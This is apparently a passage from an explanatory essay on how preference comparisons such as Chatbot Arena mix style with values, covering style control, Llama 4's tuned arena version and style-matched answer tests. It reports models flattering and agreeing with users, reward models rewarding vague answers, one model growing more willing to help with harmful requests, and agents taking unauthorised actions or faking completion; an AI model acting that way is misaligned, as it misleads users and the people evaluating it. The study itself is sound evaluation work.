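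ChatGPT's style has also continued to change sharply between versions. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had an AI judge compare models' answers to the same prompts and decide which showed more of a given trait. They summarise the results as a strength between −1 and 1:

strength = relevance × (2*p* − 1)

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one answer over the other, and *p* is how often it picks the model under study. Measured against a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, GPT-5 Chat had a strength of +0.69 for bold and italic text, while its successor, GPT-5.1 Chat, had −0.50. The strength for verbosity fell from +0.23 to −0.85, and the strength for mentioning ethical considerations barely changed, from −0.02 to −0.06. Anyone comparing GPT-5 Chat with GPT-5.1 Chat would have had to look past a very large difference in style to notice a change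 in values.

### The Llama 4 version on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, as quoted by the newsletter thezvi, cited a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one it released for download.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the model had been customised "to optimize for human preference". They also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and updated their policies. Meta defended itself by saying that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that this model's name included the word "Experimental".

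The published answers allowed Findeis and colleagues to compare the two versions. They gave the public model the same prompts and had the AI judge assess each pair of answers:

| Trait | Strength for the arena version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | +0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | +0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | +0.95 |
| Friendlier | +0.92 |
| Compliments the user's question | +0.92 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty | −0.03 |
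| Refuses to answer | −0.02 |
| Contains less harmful information | −0.02 |
| Suggests illegal activities | 0.00 |

By the formula, the arena version was more verbose in about 98% of pairs. This difference in style helped the model's ranking. When the site corrected for length and formatting, the arena version fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Tone seems to have helped too. When Arena, as the site is now called, also adjusted for emojis and emotional tone, the arena version dropped in rank. Answers with a very positive tone won 64% of the time against neutral ones, though they may also have been better in other ways.

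It is less clear whether the substance differed. The strengths for refusals and harmful content are close to zero, which could mean that the two versions behaved almost identically or that these traits were relevant to few prompts. If the versions differed over refusing on just 2% of prompts, and the arena version was always the one that answered, the strength for refusals would be −0.02, the reported value. Only a test on sensitive prompts could show whether the versions behaved alike or the difference was diluted.

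The compliments are a clearer difference in substance, though a small one. They don't show that the arena version also endorsed users' conduct more.

An earlier Llama model combined a popular style with a different approach to ethics. *VibeCheck* (2024) examined why Llama 3 70B did about as well on Chatbot Arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, even though both beat it on standard tests. Llama used more formatting and humour and commented much less on ethics. All three features were associated with winning votes, so its popularity can't be attributed to style alone.

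A developer can also tune a model for votes without training on them, by testing many versions and keeping the most popular. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. The site didn't require companies to publish every result, or guarantee that a ranked model was the same as the one on sale. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.)

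When a developer picks the highest-scoring of several versions of a model, that score is likely to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 such versions, it will be about two standard errors too high on average, or 20 points if each score has a standard error of 10. If the versions differ in style, picking the highest score also favours the style that voters like, and a change in values can come with that style, as it can in training.

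## Ways to separate style from values in a comparison

Style control is the correction that moved Meta's experimental Llama 4 version from second place to fifth on Chatbot Arena. It works on votes people have already cast. A developer can also rewrite the answers, ask raters different questions, or change when it runs the comparison.

### Style control

In August 2024 LMSYS added style differences to the Bradley-Terry model:

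P(A beats B) = σ(*β*A − *β*B + Σ *γ*·*z*)

Each *β* is a model's score, each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one style cue, and *γ* is the weight of that cue. The method needs the votes, the names of the models and a count of each cue in every answer. A logistic regression finds the scores and weights that best fit the votes. The scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers matched on the measured cues.

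LMSYS chose four cues: length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. It expressed each difference as a share of the total:

difference = (*f*A − *f*B) / (*f*A + *f*B)

A 20-token gap therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). When only one answer has a list, the difference is 1 whether that list has one item or twenty. LMSYS then put all four differences on a common scale to make their weights comparable.

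| Cues in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length weight of 0.249 gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning when the two models are equally strong and the length difference is one standard deviation. The layout weights are roughly two to four times larger when the regression leaves out length, because long answers tend to have more formatting.

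The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Layout controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

With controls for both length and layout, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and moved from fourth to third on hard prompts, though LMSYS writes that it rose substantially. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the layout control than from the length control, although length had the larger weight. How far a model moves depends on the length and layout of its answers as well as on the weight given to each.

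*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of the site's leaderboard since May 2025. The site's operators have published the ranking code as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that in August 2025 they put the search leaderboard on the plain Bradley-Terry model, without style control, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 they added terms for two other biases found in comparisons that begin partway through a chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

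The weights can also differ between groups of models and voters. In RSI Arena, ten AI agents each trained a version of the same base model, people compared the results, and the agents then trained their models further using their votes. Huang and colleagues estimated a length weight of 0.17 in the first round and 0.39 in the second, while the weight on bold fell from 0.22 to about zero. These estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, so their margins of error are wide. A developer who uses LMSYS's weights from 2024 could correct by the wrong amount.

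### Adding tone

In April 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and rated the chatbot's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. When the regression included emojis and tone, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 version dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 rose. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

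Arena instructed the labelling model to judge only style, language choice and emotional expression. But Arena's definition of a positive tone includes "supportive", and its definition of a negative tone includes "mildly critical". An answer that tells the user that hiding the debt is unfair might count as mildly critical even if it is kindly worded. The regression would then subtract part of a disagreement about values as if it were a difference in tone.

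### What style control leaves in and takes out

Style control can only adjust for cues that somebody has measured. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) controls for an unexpected one, the time an answer takes to load. Users tended to prefer slower answers. Scale AI suggests that users associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. On a leaderboard without this control, any such preference would still affect the models' scores.

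The method can also remove real differences in quality. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and can also make it better.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusted rankings are more accurate. Controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models on Compar:IA by at least ten places. On the live site, which has its own style control, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first and Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th. In the researchers' own rankings, the formatting-adjusted version matched each of seven capability tests slightly less well than the raw version did, though none of the differences was statistically clear. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings and say that only an experiment with fixed content can show what the adjustment removes. Their test concerns capability, so it doesn't show whether style control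 gives a better picture of values.

Ratings can rise with answer length even after they are adjusted for it. In RSI Arena, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points relative to an unchanged reference model after its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The longer answers may have been much better, or the adjustment may have been too small for such a large change in length.

In the hidden debt example, suppose length and layout account for 0.25 of the new version's style advantage of 0.4, and warmth accounts for the other 0.15. Controlling for length and layout leaves 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, so the new version wins 49% of comparisons and looks tied with the old one. Accurately controlling for warmth as well would lower its win rate to 45%. The developer would then know that people prefer something else about the old version, but not what it is.

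### Rewriting one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran an experiment of the kind that Zilinskas and colleagues call for. They had GPT-4o rewrite one of its own answers to increase one feature, such as length, and then rewrite the result to reduce that feature. Raters compared the two rewrites and never saw the original, so GPT-4o had edited both answers.

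The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature, had three people judge each pair, and took the majority choice. They also tested four reward models on the same pairs.

| Feature strengthened | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and structure | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Less often than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

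For a fifth feature, vagueness, the researchers did the judging themselves because the questions were technical. The reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from the researchers' on more than half of the pairs.

People mostly rejected the longer answers, unlike the raters in PRISM and on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o was told to make the answers longer without changing anything else, so much of the extra text was probably padding. This supports the idea that people often reward length because longer answers usually contain more content. But the published agreement rate implies that all three raters made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 25% if each had picked one of the two answers at random. Raters could also declare a tie, which may explain part of the difference.

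The preference for structure was much stronger, although a majority vote exaggerates it. If each rater independently chose the structured answer 80% of the time, the majority would choose it about 90% of the time. But even 80% corresponds to a style term of about 1.4, more than three times the 0.4 in the hidden-debt example. An answer with that advantage could survive a strong dislike of its values. (One detail casts some doubt on this result. The appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the pairs didn't test structure as intended.)

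Agreement with the user is mostly substance by the rewrite test, so that row doesn't measure style. The raters were reading replies to someone else's opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical work. The even split therefore fits the suggestion that outsiders reward agreement less than the person who holds the opinion does.

### Training a reward model to ignore a cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They looked for pairs in existing preference data in which neither answer had the feature. They added the feature to the rejected answer and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other answer.

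| Feature | Change in how often reward models preferred it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Agreement | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Agreement with people improved by clearly more than the margin of error only for vagueness and jargon. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. When the researchers trained against length, jargon and vagueness together, the preference for longer answers fell to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%.

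This kind of training can reduce the influence of a cue the developer already knows about. It also treats the majority's preference as correct, which is reasonable for jargon but questionable for agreement with the user. If people reward a model for taking their side, a developer may not want its reward model to do the same.

### Building a style-matched pair

To test values, a developer can reverse the design by keeping the style the same and changing the substance. This requires a third answer, the matched answer, which gives the old version's advice in the new version's style. The procedure has five steps:

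1. List what each version's answer claims, recommends, refuses, discloses and leaves out.
2. Write the old version's advice in the style of the new version.
3. Have the same editor or model revise both answers, so that traces of editing don't give one away.
4. Compare their length, layout and tone.
5. Ask people who haven't seen the first list to list the substance of the matched answer, then compare the lists.

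For the hidden debt, the matched answer could be:

> I'm so sorry you're carrying this. It sounds exhausting, and we can sort it out.
>
> **Bring it into the open**
> - Tell your husband the amount.
> - It affects his plans, so he has a fair claim to know.
>
> **Pay it down steadily**
> - Set up a fixed monthly payment from your own account.
> - Put any bonus or tax refund towards the balance.
>
> You can do this. Start with the conversation today.

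This answer and the new version's are both 69 words long, with the same sympathy, layout, repayment tips and closing encouragement. They differ on whether to tell the husband and whether his interests count.

With the invented weights, the matched answer beats the old version 60% of the time, though some of that advantage may come from the repayment tips, which the old answer lacks. The new version beats the matched answer 45% of the time and, in the ordinary comparison, beats the old version 55% of the time. The underlying terms add up: 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If a developer ran all three comparisons and the terms didn't add up, the simple formula would be wrong for these raters. A halo effect could cause this, for example if warmth made raters less likely to notice that the husband was missing.

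### Checking the rewrite

An instruction to change nothing else doesn't guarantee that the substance stays the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length feature with two answers about exercise. The short one states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health. The long one adds a detail (exercising for at least 30 minutes a day) and a hedge (people "may experience" the benefits).

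When an editor adds warmth to a response, the main risk is that the new wording also endorses the user's plan. For example, "Anyone would want to keep this private" sounds sympathetic, but it also implies that her plan is reasonable.

Besides comparing the lists, a developer can ask raters how strongly the original and the rewrite express a particular value. The scores should be close, and there should be enough ratings to rule out a difference that matters. A second editor can also put the matched answer back into plain prose. If the result no longer advises telling the husband, or gives a different reason for it, one of the two rewrites has changed the substance.

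Even with a good rewrite, people are no longer judging exactly what the model wrote. Matching style also can't expose a value change that raters like.

### Asking about a suspected value

A developer who suspects a particular change in values can ask raters about it directly. To test whether the new version gives less weight to people outside the conversation, the developer chooses prompts where this matters, such as the hidden debt, the seller with a faulty car and the tenant who damaged a shared flat. Raters score how much weight each answer gives those people, and the developer compares the versions' average scores.

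Some prompts should serve as controls. For example, a user with the same debt might live alone and ask only how to repay it. Since the debt affects nobody else, the two model versions should receive similar scores for regard for others. If the new version scores much higher or lower, raters are probably responding to their general impression of it.

For the hidden-debt answers, attentive raters should give scores like these:

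| Question | Old version | Matched answer | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How warm is this answer? | Low | High | High |
| How much does it help with repayment? | Some | High | High |
| How much does it consider the husband's interests? | High | High | None |

The last question reveals the value change. The old version and the matched answer should score the same on it, because they give the husband the same consideration. If the matched answer scores higher, its style has produced a halo effect, and the size of the difference shows how much the developer should distrust the other scores.

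The wording of the question affects the ratings. A rater asked "Is this answer ethical?" may think about kindness to the user. "Should the answer have told her to confess?" suggests the expected reply. Asking how much the answer considers the husband's interests avoids both problems.

RSI Arena shows why separate tests are useful, though it doesn't ask people about values in this way. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash became much more willing to help with harmful requests during the second round. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test made up of such requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5, as graded by an automated judge. Votes on everyday questions would be a poor way to find such a change.

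The company behind Chatbot Arena now also measures some qualities separately from preference. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a ranking for factual accuracy, added in July, and an Alignment Index, added in October. The index counts three kinds of failure by AI agents: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. A model could do well on all three and still help a wife deceive her husband, as long as it didn't deceive the wife.

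### Comparing versions at the same time

Ratings from different months can differ even when the model hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say both were bad. The study included only pairs of models with fixed versions, so a change in the votes was unlikely to come from the models.

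For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

A simple model explains how both results can be true. A voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below a personal standard:

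both are bad if max(*q*A, *q*B) < *r*

*q* is the quality of each answer as the voter sees it, and *r* is the voter's standard. When *r* rises, the voter rejects more answers but doesn't necessarily change which one they prefer.

Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations. The trend was almost as steep (1.57 points) when they accounted for the language, content, difficulty and length of the prompts. It also appeared in easy English prompts and in the periods between changes to the website. New voters don't fully explain the trend, since the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. The researchers identified voters by internet address, which more than one person may share. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

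At 1.71 points a month, the share of rejected pairs would rise by about ten points in six months. Suppose users reject 17% of the old version's answers in January and 22% of the new version's in July. If the same trend applied, the new version might be the more acceptable one. But some of the extra rejections could be objections to its values, and a developer who knows that users' standards are rising could wrongly dismiss them.

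The remedy is to show the same people both versions during the same period, in random order and without names. If the developer has to compare ratings from different periods, it can include the same fixed models in each. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other fixed models and subtracted it from each model's results, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Huang and colleagues included the same NVIDIA model in both rounds of RSI Arena and measured the other models against it.

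When raters compare models at the same time, each choice still combines style and values, so the comparison also needs matched answers or directed questions. Including a much older version of the model also helps, because small losses can add up over several updates.

### A value nobody thought to ask about

Suppose the new version has also changed in a way nobody suspects. The old version often suggested talking to a friend or a debt adviser, while the new one encourages users to rely on the model. The only trace of this in the hidden-debt answer is the phrase "we can sort it out", which looks like ordinary warmth, so the matched answer includes it as part of the style.

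| Method | Less regard for the husband | More reliance on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Style control | May lower the adjusted score, without showing why | May affect the adjusted score, or disappear into the tone term |
| Style-matched pair | The new version wins 45% | Cancels out, because both answers contain the phrase |
| Question about the husband | Exposes the change | Doesn't detect it |
| Same-time comparison | Still mixed with style | Still mixed with style |

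Rewriting both answers in the old version's plain style wouldn't help. An editor who mistook the phrase for warmth would cut it, and then neither answer would show the change in values.

An open question is more likely to reveal a value change that the developer didn't think to list. Before raters see any named values, they could read ten answers from each version and describe how the advice differs. Someone might notice that only the old version mentions other people who could help. The developer could also apply the method that finds readable features in preference data to pairs of answers from the two versions. The method could suggest such a difference without a list of values, but only if the prompts included enough situations in which a friend or an adviser could help.
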